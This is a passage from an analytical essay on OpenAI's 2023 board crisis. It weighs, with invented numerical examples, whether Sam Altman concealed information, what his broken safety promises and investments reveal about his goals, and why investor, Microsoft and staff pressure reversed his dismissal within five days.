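Altman attributes his conduct to having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. This fits several of the memo's complaints fairly well. Someone who dislikes conflict might tell Sutskever and Pachocki the different things each wanted to hear, or avoid giving Amodei a yes or a no. It could also explain why he didn't tell the directors about India, since telling them would have started an argument.

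That last example shows why the explanation only partly clears him. An executive who keeps bad news from his board to avoid an argument is still doing so on purpose, even if he gains nothing else by it. Mowshowitz thinks a strong wish to please often goes with little concern about the consequences of deceiving people, though the unnamed director he was replying to thought the combination very unusual. Someone who wants every conversation to go well may stop caring much whether what he says is true.

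Murati's complaints support a milder reading, because most of them describe a bad manager more than a dishonest one. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she wrote that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn". She asked him to bring concerns to her directly, and wrote that he would complain that work was moving too slowly while admitting that he did not know what was going on. In her deposition she called her criticism "completely management related", but she also testified that Altman was deceptive at times.

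Explanations like these weaken the inference from repeated incidents, because an honest but careless executive may produce the same incidents as a concealing one. Suppose that 10% of executives conceal on purpose, 30% are honest but careless, and 60% are honest and careful. Suppose also that an executive in either of the first two groups has an 80% chance of producing a given kind of incident, and a careful one has a 20% chance. The first incident is twice as likely with a concealer as with the average honest executive, so the board's estimate that the executive is concealing rises to 18%, as before. After five incidents, though, it has reached only 25%. More incidents of the same kind can't raise it above 25%, because they all but rule out the careful group but can't distinguish carelessness from concealment.

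To tell carelessness from concealment, the directors needed a different kind of evidence. Someone who is concealing things should mostly make misstatements that help him, while a careless person should sometimes make ones that hurt him. All three of Altman's disputed statements helped him get something he wanted, if the accounts of them are right, but nobody at OpenAI was keeping track of the mistakes that hurt him. It would also have helped to know how he behaved after someone corrected him, because an executive who promptly gives the correct information to everyone he misinformed is probably not concealing anything.

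The directors could reply that they did not need to prove intent. In their announcement, they accused Altman of not being consistently candid but did not say he had lied. If they could not rely on what he told them, they could not supervise him, whatever the cause. This is a good reply, but intent still affects what a board should do. Better procedures, such as sending the panel's decisions straight to the directors, might be enough for a careless executive, but one who was hiding things would look for a way around them. Sutskever's charge of lying made dismissal look necessary, which a charge of carelessness would not have done.

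The informants might also have had their own reasons for turning against Altman. The dispute involving Pachocki concerned Sutskever's position in the company. By several accounts, Altman had wanted Toner off the board weeks earlier. Murati became interim chief executive when Altman left.

Ambition is a poor explanation for Murati's conduct. According to Toner's testimony in Field, Murati did not want the interim job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and she was soon working to bring Altman back. Her written complaints also predate the dismissal by more than a year. Murati says the board asked for feedback and that everything she shared was accurate. She may have wanted the directors to restrain Altman and never expected them to dismiss him, in which case they misjudged what their main witness was asking for.

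Sutskever was not an obvious ally of Toner's either. He found her October paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her from the board. Both were main authors of the case against Altman, so their recent disagreement makes it harder to dismiss the case as the work of a faction. But Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for much longer, and the directors should have allowed for that when they read his memo.

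### Whether to hear Altman first

The directors could have shown Altman the accusations and asked him to respond before they voted. He might have pointed out errors, named people who remembered events differently, or shown that the panel had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. The directors could have checked specific answers like these. They would have learned little from a bare denial, because an honest executive and a dishonest one would both deny the accusations.

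The value of a hearing depends on how strong the evidence already is. Suppose a hearing gives the directors the right impression 80% of the time, whether or not the executive is concealing anything. If they already put the chance of concealment at 78%, a good performance lowers it only to 47%. That is still above the 25% threshold, so they would dismiss him however the hearing went.

If the chance starts at 31%, however, a good performance at the hearing lowers it to 10% and a bad one raises it to 64%. The directors would then keep or dismiss him depending on how he performed. If the harm of wrongly dismissing him is 1 and the harm of wrongly keeping him is 3, the hearing would cut the expected harm from a wrong decision from 0.69 to 0.32, provided that warning him did no harm itself.

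Sutskever feared that warning Altman would do great harm. In this example, the hearing isn't worth holding if an executive who is concealing something has more than a 50% chance of using the warning to prevent his dismissal. Altman's chance might well have been that high. The directors had exactly the four votes they needed, so he only had to persuade one of them, and one of the four had recently supported removing another of the four. His return within five days suggests that he could also have found plenty of help outside the board. But some of those who helped him were angry about how the directors had dismissed him, and a hearing might have made them less angry.

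On a tense call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call say he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall this and says he may have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. One director took the remark as an admission that he lied and would not stop. By then both sides were fighting over the company, and an ambiguous remark was unlikely to change either side's mind, so the exchange does not settle how useful an earlier hearing would have been.

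Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to ask the witnesses, so the fear of tipping off Altman also does not explain why he didn't. A careful person might have decided against asking Kwon or Lightcap because Altman might have found out, but Sutskever did not say he had weighed that risk. He also thought the whole process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

If the 2016 bylaws still applied, the four directors could instead have removed Altman and Brockman from the board in writing, put Altman on leave as chief executive, and then asked for his answers. He could not then have voted or tried to change the board's membership from within, and the directors could still have reinstated him if his answers were good. Employees and investors might have revolted anyway, as they did over the dismissal, but the directors could at least have told them that the board had not yet decided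 whether to dismiss him.

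## Why an executive's goals are harder to observe than false statements

If the directors had given Altman a hearing, they could have asked for the safety panel's records to settle whether it had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. They couldn't have determined his goals for OpenAI that way, because directors have to infer an executive's goals from his choices, and most choices fit more than one goal.

The directors had already received one claim of this kind. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), emailed board members that the company put product and revenue "above all else", with safety third. Leike was well placed to judge, but the directors could not confirm his claim from any record, whereas Toner had learned from the panel's documents which features it had approved.

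### When everyone says "safety first"

*Strategic Information Transmission*, by Crawford and Sobel (1982), presents the standard model of cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker. A better-informed sender tells a receiver something, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the receiver can verify statements, so the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Altman's statement about the panel's approvals was closer to the verifiable kind, whereas a chief executive's statement that he puts safety first is cheap talk.

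Cheap talk can still be informative. Suppose a chief executive knows how risky a new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the directors think every value is equally likely. They want the amount of testing to match the risk, and he always wants 0.1 less. If he gave an exact figure, they would suspect him of understating the risk. He can credibly tell them only whether it is above or below 0.7.

If the executive says the risk is below 0.7, the directors require 0.35 (the average of the risks below 0.7), and if he says it is above, they require 0.85. At a risk of exactly 0.7 he would want 0.6, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by lying about whether the risk is above or below 0.7. If he wanted 0.25 less testing than the directors, they would have no reason to believe anything he told them about the risk.

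According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything he knows if he shares the receiver's interests, but can convey nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. This is a problem for directors, because how much they should believe an executive depends on how close his goals are to theirs, which is what they are trying to find out.

Asking an executive about his goals doesn't help directors much. Whether he puts the mission or growth first, he wants their trust, because directors who trust him will interfere less. If he would say "safety first" in either case, hearing it should leave them as unsure as they were before.

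People do act on such statements, though. In late 2022 Altman emailed a graduate student at Berkeley that he was thinking of committing a billion dollars to alignment, possibly through a prize. The student had heard "vague rumors about Sam being slippery", but the email persuaded him to take leave from his studies and join OpenAI. By the spring of 2023 Altman had stopped mentioning a prize and was arguing for an in-house team. He may have meant every word of the email, but he could have sent it just as easily without meaning it.

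### What an expensive promise can show

Directors learn more from a costly signal, an act that most people with the wrong goals would be unwilling to take. One example is giving safety researchers a large share of a company's chips, since the company can't use those chips to train or run a product at the same time. A mission-first executive gets safety research he values in return, while a growth-first executive gets little he values.

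Suppose that directors think their chief executive is equally likely to be either type, and that he has promised an expensive safety measure. A mission-first executive would deliver it 70% of the time and a growth-first one 10% of the time. If he delivers, the chance that he is mission-first rises to about 88%. If he doesn't, the chance that he is growth-first rises to 75%, because 90% of growth-first executives fail to deliver and only 30% of mission-first ones do. (These numbers are also invented.)

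The directors can draw either conclusion only if they can tell whether he kept his promise. If their information about this is right 70% of the time, an apparent failure raises the chance that he is growth-first to only 61%. If the promise is so vague that he could claim to have kept it whatever he did, the chance stays at 50%.

An executive who puts growth first has good reason to make the promise, because only keeping it requires sacrifice. He gets the goodwill immediately and can decide later whether to follow through.

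### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. Leike later called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool".

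Four people who worked on or closely with the team estimated that it received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes this account. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who said the team never got close to a fifth and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

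This looks like the non-delivery in the example, but the promise was hard to measure. One of Kahn's sources said nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. If the promise meant 20% every year, or 5% a year for four years, 1% or 2% was far too little. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, the team could have been on schedule.

The estimates also give the team's share of all the company's compute, but the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI promised that compute to the problem rather than to the team, and expected "many teams to contribute". The pledge's four years do not end until July 2027.

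I still think OpenAI probably wasn't keeping the promise in any sense its researchers would have recognised. Kahn's sources described no plan to make up the shortfall later, and a company doesn't usually disband a team in the first year if it intends to deliver most of the compute in the fourth. But directors who wanted to call this a broken promise would have faced a long argument about what the promise meant.

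They would also have had to ask whose goals it revealed. According to Kahn, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team its requests had failed, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

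In their response to Leike's resignation, Altman and Brockman wrote that safety work should concentrate on testing the models the company was developing, rather than on theories about future ones. They may have given Superalignment little support because they thought other safety work was more useful. A director could disagree with that judgment without concluding that they cared only about growth.

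### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. Dario Amodei, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, says he began drafting the Charter and argued for this "merge and assist" clause.

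OpenAI gave up almost nothing when it wrote the clause, because no rival was close to meeting the condition and OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned. An executive who put growth first could have signed it as readily as one who put the mission first.

OpenAI had more to lose by keeping the charter's merger clause in 2019, when it was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with keeping the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed even after Amodei read it aloud, and a colleague had to confirm it. Altman does not remember this.

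Amodei's conclusion goes further than the provision. The Charter requires OpenAI to stop competing with the other project and to assist it, and OpenAI could do both without a merger, for example by lending the project its researchers. But Microsoft's veto would have ruled out a merger, the most complete kind of help, and the executives accepted the veto in return for money they needed immediately. A director can learn more about their priorities from that trade than from the clause itself, and would learn still more by finding out whether Microsoft would have invested without the veto.

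Amodei's account also contains a disputed statement and a disputed goal. Anyone with the contract could check whether the provision existed, but the contract would not show whether Altman had accepted it reluctantly or had never taken it seriously.

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which omits the Charter's commitment to step aside. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment. In it, Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before going further. The Charter, including the commitment, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so a director would have had to ask which document the company meant to follow.

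### What Altman's investments can show

Altman told Congress that he had no equity in OpenAI and was doing the job "because I love it". He owned no shares directly, though he had a small indirect interest through an investment fund. Of the signals in his favour, going without shares cost him the most money. Brockman testified in May 2026 that his own stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Altman, as chief executive, could presumably have had more. Someone who mainly wanted to get rich from owning OpenAI is unlikely to have turned that down.

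Altman could also gain from OpenAI's business through his stakes in other companies. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), a document shown at the trial listed his holdings in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI. At the end of 2025, these included about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

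The size of a stake matters more than the number of companies on the list. OpenAI agreed to a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras when Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million. Doubling the value of that stake would have made almost no difference to Altman, who was worth about $4 billion.

On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Altman owns around a third of Helion, so at that valuation his stake would have risen to more than $10 billion on paper.

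The committee relied on press reports for this and made no finding of its own. It asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, because the company had not disclosed how its audit committee reviewed such conflicts.

Altman's answer is that he recused himself from "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. But he also testified that he had asked the board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for the deal. An executive who recuses himself from a vote may already have determined which proposal the board considers.

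Altman's role in a deal with Reddit raised a similar problem. He took part in the negotiations while he held a large stake in Reddit, a stake he has since sold. He said that the board asked him to participate because he knew the most about the matter, that other people were in the room, and that the board would approve the final terms.

None of this shows what Altman was trying to achieve. He first invested in Helion in 2015, long before OpenAI needed enormous amounts of electricity, and an executive who put the mission first could sincerely believe that AI needs fusion power. Microsoft has also agreed to buy power from Helion. Directors would learn more from a deal in which OpenAI paid Helion more than another supplier would have charged, but Altman testified that OpenAI has never bought power from Helion.

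Full disclosure wouldn't settle what an executive wants either. Taylor, the board's chair, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. If so, the present board knows far more about these investments than the old one knew about the Startup Fund, but it still has to judge what Altman wants from the deals. PYMNTS also described a letter in which Republican state attorneys general accused him of "self-dealing". They treated his lack of direct equity as a problem because it leaves his finances less closely tied to OpenAI's success, but the same fact could also suggest that he isn't motivated by money.

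Altman may not be interested in money. A former employee recalls him saying that he cared more about power, though Altman says that he has "very little personal ambition". If the former employee is right, Altman's investments are mostly poor evidence of his goals, and refusing equity was less of a sacrifice than it seems.

### What people wrote in private

Private records seem to be better evidence of an executive's goals than what he tells others, because someone writing for himself has nobody to persuade. Musk claims in a lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders deceived him about their plans, and his lawyers obtained Brockman's diary through the suit. In 2017 Brockman wrote that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and formed a B-corp (a for-profit company with a public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote, "Financially what will take me to $1B?"

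OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accuses Musk of cherry-picking from Greg Brockman's diary and says the passages read very differently in context. Context does matter for the most damaging entry, in which Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal" the nonprofit from Musk and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman was considering whether to remove Musk from the board, which he and his colleagues did not do. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* quotes him telling the court that removing Musk would have served the mission, "but it would be hard to look at yourself in the mirror".

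The diary is good evidence that Brockman thought about becoming rich, since the $1 billion line was among his answers when he asked himself what he really wanted. It is weaker evidence that wealth was his settled goal, because he gave other answers too, and in another entry he was happy not to get rich "so long as no one else is". A director can hardly expect to identify a goal that an executive hasn't settled on. Brockman's stake of nearly $30 billion makes the $1 billion entry look like a plan, but he would own the same stake if the entry had been a passing thought.

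Amodei kept notes on Altman and Brockman for years, marked as not to be shared. He wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". He also wrote that when he pressed Brockman about his priorities, Brockman said he wanted "money and power", which Brockman disputes.

Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 to help found Anthropic, which he now runs. As a rival, Anthropic benefits when people believe that OpenAI's leaders abandoned safety. That incentive probably did not shape his earliest notes, since Anthropic did not yet exist. But in one passage he calls something from 2018 a red flag "in retrospect", so he wrote at least some of the notes with hindsight, and a reader would need to know when he wrote each one.

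His notes are most useful where they lead to something a third person can check, like the provision in Microsoft's contract, and least useful where he describes what Altman or Brockman really wanted. He saw much more of their behaviour than the directors did, but he too could only infer their motives.

### Whether a broken promise was ever sincere

Altman says his changes of position are a good-faith response to a field in which "things change extremely quickly". In *Our principles* he gives the example of GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI hesitated to release in full because of fears about the consequences, which he now considers misplaced. OpenAI would have kept some foolish commitments if it had never revised them in light of what it learned.

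Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company eventually removed the word "safely". When journalists asked about a similar omission from a tax filing, OpenAI replied that its mission "did not change". So even when the official wording changes, people can still dispute whether the underlying goal did.

The costly-signal example already allows for some of this, since 30% of its mission-first executives fail to deliver. In a field that changes quickly, the figure might be 70%. Non-delivery would then raise the chance that the executive is growth-first only from 50% to 56%. This is a real defence of Altman, but if sincere executives break most of their expensive promises, directors and employees should not have relied much on those promises.

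I would not infer what Sam Altman always wanted from OpenAI's broken promises alone. The same caution would also protect his critics, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that they were safe, the same month it secured $30 billion in new funding. Anyone who treats OpenAI's unkept promises as proof of Altman's original intentions should judge Amodei by the same rule.

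Changed circumstances explain some broken promises better than others. They don't explain the compute pledge well if Murati was right that it was never realistic. Nor do they easily explain the Microsoft provision, since on Amodei's account Altman agreed to protect the clause and the provision appeared within months. Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, says Altman habitually sets up structures that constrain him on paper and "does away with" them when the time comes. But, as with Sutskever's memo, we can't tell from examples a critic picked how many constraints Altman kept.

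Amodei recorded that an early version of Altman's goal was a lab focused on safety, "maybe not right away, but as soon as it can be". No behaviour could contradict this goal, because an executive can always say that the time for safety has not come yet.

Directors can more easily check whether an executive tells them when his position changes. An executive who has honestly changed his mind has less reason to hide it than one who never meant what he said, and directors can compare the date of the change with the date he told them. In *Our principles*, Altman promises that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The document omits the clause about assisting a rival and does not explain why.

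## Why the dismissal was reversed in five days

The four directors who dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 had the legal right to do so. By 22 November he was chief executive again, and three of the four had given up their seats. No court had ordered these changes, and OpenAI's investors had no vote.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A board can have formal authority without real authority, mainly because management knows more. In the paper's model, a board and its management each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the board finds out, it picks the project it likes best. If it doesn't, it usually does better to approve management's proposal than to choose blindly.

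Suppose part-time directors learn enough to judge for themselves in 20% of decisions, while management is well informed in 90%. The board then gets its choice in 20% of decisions. Management gets its choice in 90% of the other 80%, or 72% of the total, although the board could legally overrule it every time. In the remaining 8%, neither side knows enough, and nothing goes ahead.

This describes OpenAI's board fairly well in the years when it took Altman's word. It doesn't describe the dismissal, because on that question the directors had formed their own view and acted on it. In the basic model, an informed board gets its way, but Aghion and Tirole assume there that no decision leaves a subordinate badly off enough to quit. They mention only in passing that the right to quit matters when a superior's choice could hurt the subordinate a great deal, and a footnote adds that an organisation's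 wish to keep key people may affect who gets their way.

Those two asides fit the events of November 2023 better than the main model does. OpenAI's board could choose the chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone work for him or buy the company's shares.

### The share sale

Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to buy OpenAI shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Many employees were going to sell, some for millions of dollars. Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, later said that after the dismissal "we just immediately went to war." Within hours, the firm put the purchase on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

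Thrive had an ordinary reason to halt the deal, because it had agreed the price when Altman was chief executive and he had just been dismissed. Tying the deal to his return protected Thrive from overpaying. It also gave employees who had no opinion about his candor a large financial reason to want him back.

Other investors also preferred Altman's return to OpenAI over a new company. Fortune (2023) described Thrive, Sequoia and Khosla Ventures as perhaps the biggest losers at that point, since they had put hundreds of millions of dollars into an OpenAI led by Altman. They might have funded a new company under him and Brockman, but that would not have recovered the money they had invested in OpenAI.

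McCauley testified that she had joined the board believing OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", The Mendocino Voice reported. Under that structure, investors could not outvote the directors, but they could still withhold new money. On 17 November, much of the staff was about to receive new money from one investor.

### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before Altman did, but by Saturday evening its president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. The company could register it as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Altman this by text, according to court exhibits that GeekWire examined. Late on Sunday, after the board had chosen Emmett Shear as interim chief executive instead of reinstating Altman, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman,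 Brockman and colleagues who joined them.

Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff and match their pay and unvested shares. That was nearly twice the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI. Nadella said in his deposition that the offer "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse if the staff had gone to a competitor.

He had good reason to dislike it. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to its cloud customers and used them in its own products, and Fortune pointed out that an OpenAI without its staff might be unable to meet its obligations. Microsoft would have paid twice for something it already had. Like the venture investors, it stood to gain most if the board gave in and nobody had to move.

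Microsoft's offer still weakened the directors' position, whether or not the company wanted to carry it out. A board can usually discount a threat of mass resignation, because people who quit lose their pay and their unvested shares. Once Microsoft had offered to replace both, resigning would cost most employees very little.

### What the board did not say

On legal advice, the directors said publicly only that Altman had not been consistently candid, even as the crisis grew. Nadella recalled that he "couldn't get anything out of anybody". Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director who sat on Microsoft's board, called around to find out whether Altman had committed a clear offence such as embezzlement or sexual harassment, and found nothing. Staff were told in an internal memo that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance".

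There were some good reasons for the directors' silence. Public accusations might have led to a lawsuit, and a detailed case would have exposed Murati and Sutskever as its sources. But the directors also had other evidence, such as the safety panel's records on GPT-4, which they could have cited without naming an informant.

The board's silence made its case look weak to employees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the board has serious grounds. She guesses that a board with serious grounds would stay silent 40% of the time, and one without them 90% of the time. After hearing nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 31%. But employees could not know how much of the silence was due to the lawyers' advice.

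Employees were hearing much more from Altman's allies than from the board. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco, and he says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. His advisers included the investor Ron Conway, Airbnb's co-founder Brian Chesky, and Chris Lehane, a crisis communications specialist who maintained that effective altruists had staged a coup. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," though those reports reached her second-hand.

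### The letter

In the staff letter of Monday 20 November, more than nine in ten employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Fortune reported more than 700 signatures out of roughly 750 employees, and Axios later reported 745 out of 770.

Not everyone who signed did so out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she feared that without him the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She saw his return as the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating.

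Her reasoning depended on what she expected everyone else to do. Someone who likes her work at OpenAI has little reason to go if most colleagues are staying, but if most are leaving, staying means working at an empty company whose shares may be worth very little. A few hundred determined people can therefore bring along many others who are indifferent to the chief executive or even dislike him. Colleagues also pleaded with some hesitant employees in calls and messages, so the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what people thought.

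Few people had resigned by then. Brockman, the head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers resigned on the first night. Nobody knows how many others would have followed, since the board reversed the dismissal first. But losing a third of its researchers would have put OpenAI in serious trouble, so the directors did not need to believe that all 700 people would leave.

Aghion and Tirole argue that when a decision can't wait, a superior investigates less and is more likely to approve what subordinates propose. Executives who wanted Altman back told the directors that the company was about to collapse, and the directors had only days to find out whether this was true.

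### Murati and Sutskever

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would take over as interim chief executive the next day. By Sunday she was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board replaced her with Shear. When Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

Murati testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times. She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". One person with knowledge of a conversation between them says Altman told her that his allies were "finding bad things" to damage her reputation. Altman does not recall this. Even if he said it, she could see without a threat that the company was in danger, and she eventually signed the letter too.

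Sutskever defended the dismissal at a staff meeting on Friday afternoon. Over the weekend Altman's allies worked to win him over, and Brockman's wife, Anna, pleaded with him at the office to put things right. On Monday he signed the letter and apologised in public. He told the court that calling for Altman's return was a "Hail Mary" and that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", Observer reported. He testified that he had not worried about losing his own shares.

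Both of them still believed the complaints about Altman, but they had concluded that the company would not survive without him.

After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still three of the four directors, and they could have voted on Tuesday to keep Altman out, just as they had voted on Friday to remove him. But they no longer had any assurance that much of the company would be left for Shear to run.

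### The call with Anthropic

During the weekend the directors briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever described the talks in his deposition, and Reuters reported that he confirmed them at the trial. By his account, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He dated the proposal to Saturday 18 November, or possibly Sunday, and did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

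Sutskever joined a call with Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and at least one other person from the company. He remembered them as excited but worried about practical obstacles, which soon ended the talks. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled Toner as the most supportive.

Toner publicly disputed Sutskever's recollection, according to The New Guard. Sutskever was tentative about her role and could not remember for certain whether anyone had argued for the merger. He strongly opposed it, so colleagues who were only willing to listen may have seemed supportive to him. News reports in 2023 said that Amodei had turned the idea down, which is consistent with Sutskever's memory of obstacles but harder to reconcile with the excitement.

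Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were. Microsoft may have been one, because of the veto over mergers that Amodei had objected to in 2019. Microsoft had the veto because it had contributed 85% of the limited partners' money, according to an OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among the exhibits. If the veto still applied, the directors could not have merged with Anthropic without Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft was preparing to hire Altman.

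At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. The questions raised the suspicion that the directors had removed Altman to help Anthropic. But directors who had planned a merger would presumably have learned of the practical obstacles before the dismissal, not the day after. The merger talks look more like an improvised search for someone to run the company, especially since two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned the job down that weekend.

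### Whether OpenAI's failure could have served its mission

At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered with "something to the effect" that it would be consistent, though he thought she had said so even more directly.

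Her reported answer follows from the directors' duty to humanity, which came before the company's success or even its survival. If they believed that an untrustworthy person was about to control an extremely dangerous technology, they could reasonably have preferred no OpenAI to an OpenAI led by him. Directors who rule out the company's collapse in advance also weaken their bargaining position, because they will have to give way to anyone who can threaten it.

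Sutskever replied that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No'". He did not explain why. The best explanation comes from Campbell's reason for signing the letter. OpenAI's work could have continued even if the company failed. Many of the same researchers would have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, probably under Altman, with no charter and no nonprofit board above them.

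Toner's principle can therefore be correct and still not justify letting OpenAI fail that week. The case for letting it fail was stronger before Microsoft made its offer, when a collapse might have scattered the staff among several employers and slowed their work. Even then, the directors would have needed some reason to think those employers would be more careful than OpenAI. Toner and the other directors undid the dismissal, and she later described the choice as "Control Z" or watching the company fall apart.

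### The terms of Altman's return

Altman demanded that the directors who had dismissed him resign. They could still bargain, because nobody outside the board could remove them and a new board needed their consent. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left, while D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without their board seats, and Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct.

The parties settled the membership of the new board on Tuesday 21 November, partly in text messages between Altman and Microsoft's leaders. Altman named candidates and asked whether Microsoft could accept them. Nadella answered "No" to one, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave another a "strong strong no". GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella had objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their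 ties to Microsoft's competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in 2024.

Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board did have the formal authority to do so. But Microsoft was offering jobs to OpenAI's whole staff, so his objections carried a good deal of weight with directors who were trying to end the crisis.

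Altman proposed the final arrangement, with Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo as directors and Taylor handling the inquiry. An executive accused of misleading the board was therefore helping to choose its next members. But the new board was not obviously compliant. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman four days earlier, and Altman accepted Summers even though Smith warned him that Summers was "so mercurial" and that relying on him was "too risky".

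Opinions differ on how independent the newcomers were. McCauley testified that she had worried about Taylor's deference to Altman when the board considered him for a seat on an earlier occasion. Sutskever, who had just as much reason to be suspicious, said he knew of nothing that would make him doubt Taylor or Summers. Nadella welcomed the change as a step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance", and Fortune reported that both Microsoft and Altman wanted seats on the larger board that the three would create. (In public, Nadella had said that Microsoft did not want one.)

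### The chance that a dismissal would hold

A board can judge its chief executive correctly and still be wrong to dismiss him if the dismissal is unlikely to last. Suppose a dismissal that lasts is worth 10 to the organisation's purposes, one that others reverse is worth −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the dismissal lasts, its expected value is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than one third.

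One third sounds easy to reach, but several things had to go right at once. Suppose the removal holds only if most of the staff stay, the main partner stays neutral and the interim chief executive supports the decision. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 34%, which is barely enough. If one of the three has only a 60% chance, the total falls to 29% and the directors should wait. (In practice the three would tend to go together, which makes the chance of all three somewhat higher.)

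OpenAI's directors could not have calculated such a number, but they could have known more than they apparently did. The share sale was close to completion, and they could easily have asked who would lose money if it fell through. It was public knowledge that Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models. Microsoft's exact response was harder to foresee, but offering to hire the people who built those models was a fairly obvious move.

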